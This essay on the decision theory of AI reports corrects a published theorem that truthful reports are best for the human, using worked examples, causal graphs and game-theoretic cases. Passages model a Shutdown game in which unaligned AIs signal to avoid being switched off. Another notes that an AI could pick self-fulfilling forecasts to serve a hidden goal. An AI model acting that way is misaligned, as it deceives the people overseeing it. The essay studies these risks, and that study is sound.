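Van Merwijk and colleagues require the graph to be "soluble", which means the decider can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules they followed earlier. A graph is always soluble if the decider remembers all their past decisions and observations. The theorem also excludes the value of remembering one's own past decision, because the graphical test can fail there. Suppose a person makes two choices and their payoff depends on both. According to the test, remembering the first choice might help with the second. But the person could settle on the best pair of choices in advance, and then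 they wouldn't need to remember the first.

A past decision can be worth remembering if the decider has forgotten the reason for it. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example, which we adapt to the engineer. On Monday the engineer sees which side of a coin is up and sets a switch. By Friday they have forgotten the coin, but they get 1 for naming that side correctly. If they can see the switch on Friday, they can always get 1 by setting it on Monday to match the coin. If they can't see it, they get 0.5 on average, so remembering Monday's decision is worth 0.5.

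A test by Lee and Bareinboim (2020) can show that some observations are worthless even when the decider forgets things. Nobody had proved that the test finds every observation that the graph shows to be worthless. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary. In a graph where every decision can influence the utility and every observation has an open path to it, if that condition fails for every observation, then each observation is valuable in some model that fits the graph. Whether the test's other conditions are necessary remained open.

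### The engineer's own test

Suppose the engineer can test each update, and the test is right about 90% of sound updates and 90% of faulty ones. Out of 100 updates, 66 pass (63 sound and 3 faulty) and 34 fail (7 sound and 27 faulty). The engineer ships the updates that pass and holds the rest, for an average payoff of (63 × 10 − 3 × 20) / 100 = 5.7.

A truthful report from the AI would still raise this to 7, but it now adds only 1.3 instead of 6. Shipping the 7 sound updates that failed the test adds 0.7, and holding the 3 faulty ones that passed adds 0.6.

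| Accuracy of the engineer's test | Engineer's payoff without the AI | What the AI's truthful report adds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 1 | 6 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 7 | 0 |

With a perfect test, all reporting policies tie at 7, since the engineer can ignore the report. Truthful reporting is still among the best policies for the engineer, but so are constant reports, random reports and consistent lies.

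We can't tell how much an AI adds from its accuracy either. Suppose the AI is right only 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the test's errors. Its reports would be worth 4.7 to an engineer without a test, but only 0.09 to an engineer with the test. They change what the engineer with the test does only when an update fails the test and the AI calls it sound. This happens for 9 updates in 100, and on average 2.7 of those 9 are faulty. If the AI made exactly the same errors as the test, it would add nothing.

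*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes from this kind of overlap that an AI can perform better on its own yet help its user very little, if it has improved at things the user already knows. However, two independent pieces of evidence may each be too weak to change a decision but strong enough together. An AI that has one piece is then worth more to someone who has the other than to someone who has nothing, and the two coins are the extreme case of this.

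### Measuring what each side adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turned this idea into a measure of what an AI could add. They estimate the best payoff anyone could reach from people's recorded decisions alone, then how much higher it could be with the AI's predictions as well.

The researchers tested the measure on 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They showed everyone six facts about each house but disguised two so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to bring its accuracy down. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the researchers estimated that the first could reduce error by 4.6 percentage points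 beyond the best use of people's own guesses, and the second by only 2.0.

The first AI did help people slightly more, reducing their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second. One likely reason the difference was so small is that people also make mistakes with information they already have, and an AI that repeats this information can still correct those mistakes. The difference was larger (6.9 versus 5.3 points) when participants also saw an explanation that highlighted where the AI's prediction added something to human guesses.

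Humans can also have information that an algorithm lacks, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score combines nine facts about each patient. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right for 60% of patients, while physicians were right for 55%. Both the rule and the physicians admitted nearly all the patients who turned out to need admission.

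Alur and colleagues tested whether the physicians knew anything beyond those nine facts by pairing patients for whom all nine were identical and swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the physicians had no further relevant information, swaps should remove errors about as often as they add them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps added errors and only 2 removed any, so the physicians' decisions evidently reflected something that the nine facts left out. Because this is a test of conditional independence, it can detect extra information but doesn't measure how much utility that information adds. It also doesn't account for decisions that themselves change the outcome, as admission to hospital might.

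Guo and colleagues found that, in chest X-ray diagnosis, each of five AI models provided useful information that radiologists' written reports lacked, and vice versa. But people may fail to use the information an AI gives them. In data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%. They would have done better to set aside their own impressions and make the best possible use of the AI's predictions.

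## The theorem that truth is best for the person who acts

The engineer averages 7 when the AI reports truthfully and 1 when it always reports "sound". Ward and colleagues aimed to prove that truthful policies are always best for the human, provided that the report affects the human's utility only through what the human does. The idea is right, but the condition they printed does not express it. The theorem has counterexamples under that condition, and the condition can fail in a game they meant it to cover. The theorem is true if two other conditions both hold.

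### The published lemma and theorem

Let F(π) be the expected utility of a human who responds as well as possible to the reporting policy π. Let G(π) be the expected utility the same human could get if they saw V as well as the report.

Lemma 1 of Ward and colleagues states that F(π) ≤ G(π) for every π, as long as the human gets no utility from observing V in itself. The argument is the same as for a person deciding alone, who can always ignore extra information. It carries over to a game because the AI's policy stays the same when the human also observes V.

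Theorem 2 concerns one AI and one human. Its condition is that, for every report and every act,

Pr(U | R, A) = Pr(U | A)

so that, to someone who knows the human's act, the report says nothing more about the human's utility. The conclusion is that a truthful policy gives the human the most they can get under any reporting policy. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Let π be a truthful policy. By definition, the human acts exactly as they would if they also saw V.
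2. The same acts bring the same utility, so F(π) = G(π).
3. For any other policy π′, Lemma 1 gives F(π′) ≤ G(π′). (The printed proof cites "theorem 1" here, but it needs Lemma 1.)
4. Therefore F(π) ≥ F(π′).

Step 4 does not follow from the other steps. They show that a truthful policy reaches its own ceiling, G(π), and that any other policy stays at or below its own ceiling, G(π′). To compare the two policies, we also need to know that G(π′) is no higher than G(π). This is true in the engineer's case, because an engineer who sees whether the update is faulty averages 7 whatever the AI says. But the proof does not show that the ceiling is the same for all policies in general.

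Ward and colleagues use their printed condition in step 2, but they don't need it there. If the AI's policy and the human's action in every case stay the same, the human's utility does too.

### The condition can fail where the theorem holds

Ward and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a Shutdown game. An AI is either aligned with the human's preferences (V = 1) or not (V = −1), and it knows which. It signals by helping humans (R = 1) or not helping them (R = −1). The human sees the signal and either leaves the AI on (A = 1) or shuts it down (A = −1). The human's utility is V × A, so they gain 1 by leaving an aligned AI on or shutting an unaligned one down, and lose 1 otherwise.

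Ward and colleagues say the graph shows that the condition holds, because every path from R to U goes through A. That is true of the only path that follows the arrows, R → A → U. But conditional independence depends on all paths, whichever way the arrows point. The path R ← V → U doesn't go through A, and knowing A doesn't block it.

The open path can matter. For example, suppose 80 out of 100 AIs are aligned. An aligned AI signals 1 with probability 0.9, and an unaligned one signals 1 with probability 0.7.

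| | Signals 1 | Signals −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 72 | 8 |
| Unaligned | 14 | 6 |
| Share aligned | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Most AIs are aligned after either signal, so the human's best response is to leave every AI on. The act is then always 1, whatever the signal. Given the act alone, the human gains 1 with probability 0.8, but that probability is 0.84 if the signal was 1 and 0.57 if it was −1, so the printed condition fails. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the human averages 0.6 under this policy and 1 under a truthful one, so the condition is not necessary.

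In the original game the two types are equally likely, and the equation holds whenever the human plays a best response. The graph doesn't show why. With even odds, one value of any informative signal makes "aligned" more likely than not, and the other makes it less likely than not. The human then acts differently after the two values, so the act reveals the signal.

Requiring the equation to hold for every pair of policies, whether or not they are best responses, would be too strict. Suppose that reports have no direct effect on utility, that the human always takes the same act, and that the AI reports "yes" when its data are x and "no" otherwise. The equation then holds only if the act has the same average utility after both reports. If that were so for every x and every act, the AI's data would not help the human choose an act. All reporting policies would tie, so the theorem would be only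 trivially true.

### The condition can hold where the theorem fails

Now suppose that the human's utility is −V × R, where V and R are each 1 or −1, and that the human's actions don't affect it. The human always gets −1 if the AI truthfully reports R = V, and always gets 1 if it reports R = −V. Utility is constant under each policy, so the report gives no further information about it. The printed condition therefore holds under both policies, even though the truthful one gives the human the worst possible result.

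The equation misses this because it compares reports within one policy. The harm here appears only when we compare one policy with another.

The printed condition also fails to account for what else the AI may know. Let V and W be independent fair bits. The AI sees both, and the human earns 1 for guessing W correctly and 0 otherwise. If the AI reports V, the human learns nothing about W and gets 0.5 on average. If it reports W, the human always gets 1. The equation holds under the first policy because utility is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the report and the act, and under the second because the human's guess reveals the report.

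| Case | Reporting policy | F: human sees the report | G: human also sees V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Always "sound" | 1 | 7 |
| Engineer | True statements | 7 | 7 |
| Utility −V × R | R = V | −1 | −1 |
| Utility −V × R | R = −V | 1 | 1 |
| Guessing W | R = V | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guessing W | R = W | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the ceiling from the proof. It stays at 7 for the engineer but changes with the AI's policy in the other two cases. In those cases F equals G under every policy listed, so all four policies count as truthful under Ward and colleagues' definition. The human can therefore do worse under one truthful policy than under another.

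The engineer could have the same problem as the person guessing W. Suppose that half of the faults are minor and half are severe, and that the logs show which. Shipping an update with a minor fault earns 4, and shipping one with a severe fault loses 44. An engineer who knows only that an update is faulty still expects −20 from shipping it, so the engineer still averages 7 if the AI truthfully reports whether each update is faulty. But if the AI made false statements about V by calling only the severe faults "faulty", the engineer would also ship the 15 updates in 100 with minor faults and do better, averaging 7.6.

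### No side effects, and nothing relevant left out

Two conditions exclude these cases. The **no-side-effect condition** is that the report can change the human's utility only by changing what the human does. This means that the human's average utility u(x, o, r, a) is the same for every report r once x, o and a are fixed, so we can write it as u(x, o, a).

This is a claim about cause and effect, unlike the printed equation. Everitt and colleagues define an intervention as setting a variable to a constant, in place of the rule that normally produces it, and leaving all other rules unchanged. We can test for side effects by holding the data, the human's information and the human's act fixed, and switching the report from "sound" to "faulty" by intervention. If the human's average utility never changes, the condition holds. The answer doesn't depend on the AI's policy, because the intervention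 replaces that policy.

On the graph, the condition holds if every path that follows the arrows from R to U goes through A. So Ward and colleagues' remark about the paths in the Shutdown game does show that the game has no side effects. When utility is −V × R, by contrast, switching the report reverses the sign of the human's utility.

The **sufficiency condition** is that, given V, the human's own information and the human's act, the rest of the AI's data says nothing more about the human's utility. If two possible bodies of data x and x′ agree on V, then for every o compatible with both and every act a,

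u(x, o, a) = u(x′, o, a)

This condition fails for the person guessing W, and for the engineer when some faults are minor. It must hold if V, O and A together block every path from X to U in the graph. This is the same as the test for a nonrequisite observation, applied to X for a human who already sees V.

The human's own information can break this condition, as in the exclusive-or case. Suppose the AI sees V and one coin, the payoff depends on V and a second coin that nobody sees, and the human knows whether the two coins match. If the AI reports only V, it leaves out the first coin's result, which the human could use to work out the second.

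The sufficiency condition always holds when V is the complete data X. But a human who could read and understand all of X would not need a summary, so in practice the question must be chosen so that V is short enough to report and still covers everything in the data that bears on the decision.

### The repaired theorem

The theorem below is a reconstruction from published pieces and does not appear in this form in any one of them. It combines Ward and colleagues' definition of a truthful policy with Blackwell's work on garblings and the causal conditions just described. It has four premises:

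- **No side effects.** The report changes the human's utility only by changing the human's act.
- **Sufficiency.** V covers everything in X that bears on the human's utility, given O and A.
- **Garbling.** The AI produces R from X alone, and any randomness it adds is unrelated to the rest of the world.
- **Knowledge.** The human knows the reporting policy and plays a best response to it.

Under these premises, no reporting policy gives the human more than

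C = E[max over a of E(U | a, X, O)] = Σ P(x, o) · max over a of u(x, o, a)

and every policy that is truthful about V gives exactly C.

**The ceiling.** Take any reporting policy π and any human policy σ. With no side effects, the human's expected utility is

Σ P(x, o) · π(r | x) · σ(a | r, o) · u(x, o, a)

summed over all x, o, r and a. The garbling premise is what allows us to write π(r | x) without mentioning o or anything else. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the same property in proving Blackwell's theorem: once someone knows the original signal, a garbled version of it tells them nothing more about the state of the world.

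Replacing each u(x, o, a) with the highest value that any act could achieve for that x and o can't lower the sum. The new value doesn't depend on a or r, so we can sum σ(a | r, o) over a and then π(r | x) over r. Both sums equal 1, so the total is C, which depends on neither policy.

By the sufficiency condition, if two bodies of data have the same V, then given the same O, an act that is best for one is also best for the other. A human who sees V and O can therefore always choose the best act for the actual data without seeing the data. So G(π) = C for every reporting policy. This step is missing from the original proof. Under a truthful policy, the human does as well as if they had seen V, so F(π) = G(π) = C.

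For the original engineer, C is 7. In the Shutdown game it is 1, whatever the share of aligned AIs.

It is also possible to see where other policies lose utility. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, give a compact formula for the value of a signal. Applied to reports, it becomes

F(π) = Σ over r, o of [max over a of Σ over x of P(x, o) · π(r | x) · u(x, o, a)]

Here the human picks one act for all the data that lead to the same report, while the formula for C allows a different act for each body of data. A policy leaves the human worse off exactly when it gives the same report for data that call for different acts and the human's own information doesn't separate them. An AI that always reports "sound" gives the same report for sound and faulty updates, which leaves the human worse off by 6.

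### What happens when a premise fails

The proof of the ceiling needs only the no-side-effect and garbling premises, so C is still the most the human can get if sufficiency fails. But a report of V alone may then fall short of C. The shortfall is the value of information of X to a human who already knows V and O. This shortfall is 0.5 for the person guessing W, and 0.6 for the engineer who doesn't learn which faults are minor.

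Sufficiency is also stronger than the theorem needs. It is enough that, for each V and O, a single act is best for all the data consistent with them. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision with three states and two acts. Act 0 pays 1 in state 1, act 1 pays 1 in state 2, and all other payoffs are 0. Let V be whether the state is 2. Sufficiency fails because act 0 pays differently in states 0 and 1. Yet a human who knows V never does better by knowing more, since act 0 is at least as good as act 1 in both states.

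If the report's side effects are small, a truthful policy is still close to the best. Suppose that switching the report, with everything else fixed, changes the human's average utility by at most δ, and that the other premises hold. Then a truthful policy gives the human at most δ less than the best policy. To prove this, take the lowest utility across all reports for each x, o and a. A human who sees V can guarantee the best average of these lowest utilities, and no policy can exceed that average by more than δ. When utility is −V × R, δ is 2, and the gap between the two policies is exactly 2.

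The garbling premise excludes an AI that gives the human access to information outside X, such as Ward and colleagues' AI that can pass on an intelligence report it hasn't read. The theorem can include such cases if we count the report as part of X when calculating the ceiling, even though the AI can't adapt its policy to the report's contents.

Sometimes the AI's data don't determine V, so no report can help the human as much as seeing V would. The theorem still applies if the AI reports on something its data do determine, such as the probability of a fault. Suppose the engineer has no test of their own. Given the logs, the probability of a fault is zero in 40% of cases, 40% in another 30% of cases, and 60% in the remaining 30%. An AI that gives its best guess reports "sound" in the first two groups. The engineer ships in both, gaining 10 on average in the first and losing 2 on average in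 the second, for an overall average of 3.4. If an AI reports the probabilities instead, the engineer ships only in the first group and averages 4, the highest average possible with these logs. Both AIs are honest, but only the second one's report satisfies the sufficiency condition.

### Why the human must know the policy

No human policy can beat the ceiling, and reaching it depends on interpreting the reports correctly. The engineer's average falls to −6 if the engineer takes inverted reports literally, or hears true reports but is convinced that the AI always lies. For an engineer with that conviction, true reports are the worst the AI could give.

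The graph also shows that the human needs this knowledge. If we add the AI's policy as a variable with an arrow into R, the report becomes a common effect of the policy and the data, so observing it opens the path between them. In van Merwijk and colleagues' terms, the reporting graph is not soluble, because the human can't work out the best way to act on a report without knowing the AI's policy.

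A person may know how AI systems behave in general without knowing the policy of the one they are using. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares learners who know the source of each signal with learners who see only the signal. Suppose half the sources are always right and the other half always wrong. A learner who knows the source learns the state from one signal, but one who sees only the signal learns nothing, because it is equally likely to be true or false. In general, signals from unknown sources are worth exactly as much as signals from a single source that behaves like the average of those sources.

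With such an even mix of AIs, the engineer would average 1, the same as without any reports. The average would rise to 7 if all of the AIs were truthful, or if all of them lied and the engineer knew it.

The loss is smaller when no source tends to report the opposite of the truth. Suppose a third of the AIs report truthfully, a third always say "sound", and a third always say "faulty". An engineer who knows which AI is speaking averages 7 with the first kind and 1 with the others, or 3 overall. One who doesn't know receives a report that is right two thirds of the time, whether the update is sound or faulty, and averages about 2.67. Immorlica and colleagues also show that, with two states and two signals, extra data can make up for not knowing the sources if none of them is misleading in this way. More additional signals are needed when the average source is less informative.

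### Several AIs

The ceiling also applies when several AIs report, if X stands for all their data combined. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outcome of any vote or debate among AI agents is a garbling of their pooled information. A human who hears only the outcome can't do better than one who has the pooled data and uses it well.

A result about sellers in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) is a special case of the repaired theorem. In the model, a buyer can buy from one of two sellers or from neither. Each seller knows only whether their own product is high or low quality. The buyer gains a fixed amount g from a high-quality product, loses g on a low-quality one, and gets 0 by not buying.

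The buyer can't get more than g when at least one product is good, or more than 0 when both are bad. Whatever the sellers signal and however the buyer responds, the buyer's average is therefore at most

g × (1 − P(both are low quality))

If both sellers report truthfully, the buyer always knows which products are good and reaches this limit. If each product independently has an even chance of being good, truthful reports are worth 0.75g to a buyer who would otherwise expect 0.

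Each seller wants to make the sale regardless of quality, and so may have reason not to report truthfully. Teja and colleagues find that when the buyer simply best-responds, truthful reporting is an equilibrium only under certain conditions on the prior probabilities. The theorem that truth is best for the human doesn't address whether the AI has reason to report truthfully, because none of its premises involve the AI's utility.

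### True statements are not the only best reports

The converse of the repaired theorem also holds. Since G(π) = C for every policy, a policy that gives the human C must satisfy F(π) = G(π), and with one human, any policy that satisfies this equation is truthful. Under the four premises, then, the policies that are best for the human are exactly the truthful ones.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Ward and colleagues define truthful policies by their effect on the human's act, and that definition already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem adds that the upper limit on how well the human can do is the same for all policies, so if the human would gain nothing by seeing V, they can't gain by having the AI adopt another policy either.

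The theorem does not imply that the AI has to make true statements. Reports that reveal more than V do just as well, and so do reports that are always inverted. Rauh and colleagues treat signals as equivalent if they differ only in how the outputs are labelled. If the data are worthless to the human, even random noise is among the best reports.

A policy that reports the truth more often can still be worse for the human. Suppose the AI's reports are equally accurate for sound and faulty updates, and the engineer knows how accurate they are. Reports that are true 70% of the time are as useful to the engineer as a test that is 70% accurate, and they give an average of 3.1. Reports that are true only 10% of the time give an average of 5.7, because the engineer can reverse them and be right 90% of the time.

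Policies that err equally often can also differ in value. Rauh and colleagues compare two signals about a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first is always right in state 1 and wrong a tenth of the time in state 0, and the second has these error rates reversed. If the human earns 2 for matching state 0 and 1 for matching state 1, the first signal is worth 1.4 and the second 1.45. Neither is a garbling of the other, so the order would be reversed if the human earned more for matching state 1 than state 0. Blackwell's ranking leaves many such pairs unranked, which led *Weighted Garbling* (2024) to propose a more permissive order.

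If the sufficiency condition fails, two partial reports can carry the same information about V and still differ in value. In Rauh and colleagues' decision with three states, states 0 and 1 each have probability 3/8 and state 2 has probability 1/4. A truthful report of whether the state is 2 is worth 0.625. Rauh and colleagues also construct two noisy signals, each equal to 0 half the time. When either signal is 0, the state is certainly not 2, and when it is 1, the chance of state 2 is one half. One signal is worth 0.5 and the other 0.375. The less valuable signal often picks out state 0, where the human earns nothing whatever they do, and is worse at separating state 1 from state 2. If the sufficiency condition held and the human had no information of their own, the two signals would be worth the same, because a report's value would depend only on its information about V.

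## When the report affects the human other than through their decision

The repaired theorem assumes that a report can change the human's utility only by changing what the human does. Real reports often affect it in other ways, because they leave records, other people read them, and a forecast can change the events it describes. In some of these cases the human would do better without the truth. In others the human still does best with the truth, but the AI has to deliver it differently or answer a different question.

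### Reports that are costly in themselves

The engineer's firm might record every "faulty" report, and the engineer might lose 8 to the extra paperwork each time, whether they ship or hold. If the AI reports truthfully, the engineer gains 10 on each of the 70 sound updates in 100 and loses 8 on each of the 30 faulty ones, for an average of 4.6. An engineer who has the test that is right 90% of the time would now do better with no AI, averaging 5.7.

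Whether true reports are better than silence depends on how much the engineer already knows. If each "faulty" report lowers the engineer's payoff by c, true reports give an average payoff of 7 − 0.3c. This is better than silence as long as c is below about 4.3 for the engineer with the test, or below 20 for an engineer without one.

The loss comes from the record, so an engineer who can get the same information off the record averages 7 again. (This counts only the engineer's utility, and the firm may have good reasons to want a record.) If every report leaves a record, the engineer can still choose when to ask. If they ask only about the 66 updates in 100 that pass their own test, they ship 63 sound ones and lose 8 for each of 3 "faulty" reports, averaging 6.06. Asking about the 34 that fail the test would lower their average, because 27 of them are faulty.

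A signal can also benefit the human directly. In the Shutdown game of Ward and colleagues, the AI signals by helping humans or not helping them, but the human's payoff depends only on whether they shut down the right AIs. Suppose that help also adds h to the human's payoff, and its absence subtracts h. An AI that helps exactly when it is aligned gives the human 1 on average, because the human always makes the right decision and the AI is equally likely to help or not, so the added and subtracted h cancel out. An AI that always helps gives the human h on average, because a human who learns nothing averages 0 from the shutdown decision. If h is above 1, the human is better off with the AI that always helps, although its policy is not truthful. An AI that always helps and states its type in a separate message would be better still, giving the human 1 + h.

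### Reports that other people react to

Two farmers each have a field. They know that one field will yield 100 units and the other nothing, and that each is equally likely to fail. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the harvest they end up with, so the first 50 units add more utility than the next 50. If they agree now to share the harvest, each gets 50 units and a utility of about 7.07. If an AI first announces truthfully which field will fail, the farmer with the good field has no reason to share. One farmer then gets a utility of 10 and the other 0, an average of 5.

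*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) makes this point about trade in general. Risk-averse people who have not yet traded would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet, because an announcement would expose them to a risk they could otherwise share. If they trade first, the announcement does no harm, so the same true report would not hurt the two farmers if it came after they signed their agreement.

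An early announcement can also help, for example by letting the farmers send all their water to the good field. If they have already agreed to share, any increase in the harvest helps both. If they have not, each farmer's expected utility is half the square root of the harvest, so the good field would have to yield more than 200 for the announcement to leave them better off than sharing without it. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) models both effects in a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves but weakens the insurance they can give one another. Where shared insurance is the better protection, public information is harmful even if it is free and precise.

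A private report helps the farmer who receives it if the other farmer doesn't suspect it. The informed farmer can then agree to share only when their own field is going to fail, and averages about 8.54 while their neighbor averages 3.54. But a neighbor who knows about the AI will realize that any offer to share comes from someone with a failing field, and will refuse. Both farmers are then back to an average of 5.

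In this last case the neighbor never sees the report, so switching it from one message to the other doesn't change what the neighbor does. The no-side-effect condition therefore holds, yet the informed farmer would do better if the AI said nothing and the neighbor knew it, because the neighbor reacts to the AI's policy and not to any particular report. The repaired theorem doesn't cover this case. It has only one AI and one human, and its proof assumes that the human's payoffs and the probabilities of the data are the same under every reporting policy. A third person who adjusts to the policy can change either.

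The change in probabilities is easiest to see with business rivals. Two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If neither sees the other's choice, each produces 4 and earns 16. If an AI instead truthfully tells one firm what its rival has produced, and the rival knows beforehand that it will, the rival produces 6. The informed firm's best response is to produce 3, so it earns 9 while the rival earns 18. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) cites this kind of harm to a second mover as a standard example of information that hurts the player who receives it.

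Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that such examples compare equilibria of two different games. Neyman proves that if both situations belong to one larger game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves. This result applies to the secretly informed farmer, but it gives little assurance to a human whose rivals know which AI that human uses.

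Who hears the truth can matter as much as whether anyone hears it. In one card game, a player guesses the color of a card aloud, and then a second player guesses. If they agree, each gets 2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

| Who learns the color, as both players know | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
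| Only the first | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second | 1 | 4 |

With no information, the second player does best by contradicting the first, and each wins half the time. When both know the color, both name it. When only the first player knows, the second copies the first player's guess, so even a private report to the first player helps neither of them. The second player gains from a truthful report only when the first player doesn't hear it.

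In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study an informed outsider of this kind, whom they call a maven. They measure the maven's power as the set of outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to transmit. An AI whose reports reach several people with conflicting interests is in a similar position, and reporting truthfully to all of them is only one of its options.

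Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify games in which more information is good for everyone. In each of these games, a single outcome is at least as good for every player as anything else they could achieve with the information. Bassan and colleagues prove that this outcome is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. A person deciding alone is a special case. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that games in which all players receive the same payoff are another, and that the result is limited to games in which everyone acts once and at the same time.

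The card game has no outcome that is best for both players, because the best result for one leaves the other with nothing. Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. When no outcome in a set of possible payoffs is best for every player, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

### Predictions that change what they predict

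The engineer might ask whether customers will run into a fault this week, rather than whether an update is faulty. If the update is faulty, either answer will turn out to be false, because the engineer holds the update after a "yes" and ships it after a "no". The definition of a truthful policy doesn't apply to this question, because it requires a V that does not depend on the human's decision.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe the same problem with Covid-19 forecasts. In their simplified example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Cases are certain to be few with distancing and many without it, so every forecast is wrong. They propose forecasting the result of each option (here, many cases without distancing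 and few with it), because that forecast stays correct whatever the policymakers do.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the act blocks every path in the graph between the forecast and the outcome. If some path stays open, at least one model that fits the graph has no correct conditional forecast. For the engineer, the conditional question is what customers will see if the update ships, which depends only on whether the update is faulty. The engineer still does best with a truthful report, but needed to ask this question instead of the original one.

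Conditional forecasts help less when the report works through other people's decisions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the figure, so the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

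| Published probability | Actual probability after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |

Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if the forecaster still believes it after making it. Here, only 10%, 60% and 90% qualify. The newspaper could instead report how likely a run is if many people withdraw their money, but depositors want to know whether many people will withdraw it.

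A depositor who would lose 100 in a run expects to lose 10, 60 or 90, depending on which of the three honest forecasts the newspaper publishes. An honest AI won't necessarily choose the best of these for the depositor, and payment for accuracy would favor either the lowest or the highest forecast, depending on the payment rule. The depositor would do slightly better than under any of the three if the newspaper published the false figure of 0% and readers believed it. Once readers knew that the AI always reports 0%, they would learn nothing from the figure.

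The number of honest forecasts depends on how people react. If the actual probability changes smoothly with the published one, there is at least one honest forecast. The Covid-19 example has none because the policymakers' response jumps at one half. If the actual probability also always changes by less than the published one does, there is exactly one honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could try to use such a forecaster only where there is a single honest forecast and its result is desirable.

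Some researchers have proposed asking the AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the answer knows they are not in the situation it describes. For example, if the chance of a bank run would be 30% without a forecast, but publishing "30%" lowers it to 24.6%, a depositor who relies on the published figure is misinformed.

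Heitzig accepts that answers influence the world and is more concerned about the AI choosing among them. An AI that can pick any of several self-fulfilling answers might learn to pick the one that suits a hidden goal. Heitzig therefore proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. It must give the smallest set C for which

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C }

where f(C′) is the probability that results if people take C′ as the answer and act on it. However people narrow the answer down, the result then stays within the set, and the set contains nothing that could not result in this way. The empty part counts too, and stands for giving no answer.

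For yes-or-no events, Heitzig also considers a version in which the answer must be a range. Under a mild assumption about people's reactions, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that the AI would reach by repeatedly updating its forecast. If that assumption held for the bank, a no-forecast probability of 30% would give a range of 10% to 30%. A no-forecast probability of 70% would give 70% to 90%, even though a published forecast of 10% would also have come true. The rule leaves the AI no choice of answer, but the answer does not depend on what is best for the depositor.

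A prediction can also look accurate afterwards because people responded to it badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. It decides to treat only those who, according to a model, will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors usually die sooner, so they no longer receive treatment, even though their tumors respond best to it.

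Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors and 70% of those with slow-growing ones survived for six months when everyone received treatment. Without treatment, only 20% of the first group survive. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, and the gap between them has grown from 30 to 50 percentage points, so a check of its ranking would make it look better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of harm does not require extreme treatment effects.

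The predictions affect these patients only through the hospital's decisions, so there is no side effect. A doctor who knew how each kind of tumor responds could use the same predictions to treat the right patients. The hospital needed to know how long each patient would live with treatment and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the simple models they study, that a model has not changed any outcomes if its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes both before and after the hospital adopts it. A useful prediction may therefore become less accurate once people act on it.

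### When the human would rather not know

Suppose a person has a one in five chance of carrying a gene for an untreatable disease. Retiring early is worth 10 to them if they carry the gene and −5 if they don't, while continuing to work is worth 0 either way. With no information, they keep working and get 0. If they learn the truth and retire only if they carry the gene, they average 2. But if learning that they carry the gene also causes dread worth −15, the average falls to −1, and they would rather not be told.

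Ward and colleagues exclude this case in Lemma 1, which requires that any given set of policies give the human the same utility whether or not they also see V. The carrier example does not meet this requirement, because a carrier who keeps working in either case gets 0 without seeing V and −15 after seeing it.

Dread depends on what the person believes after hearing the report, and therefore also on the AI's policy, whereas the engineer's paperwork depends on the words themselves. If the person knows that the AI tells everyone "You carry the gene", hearing it causes no dread. A code word that the person understands causes as much dread as plain language, so changing the channel cannot give the person the knowledge without the dread.

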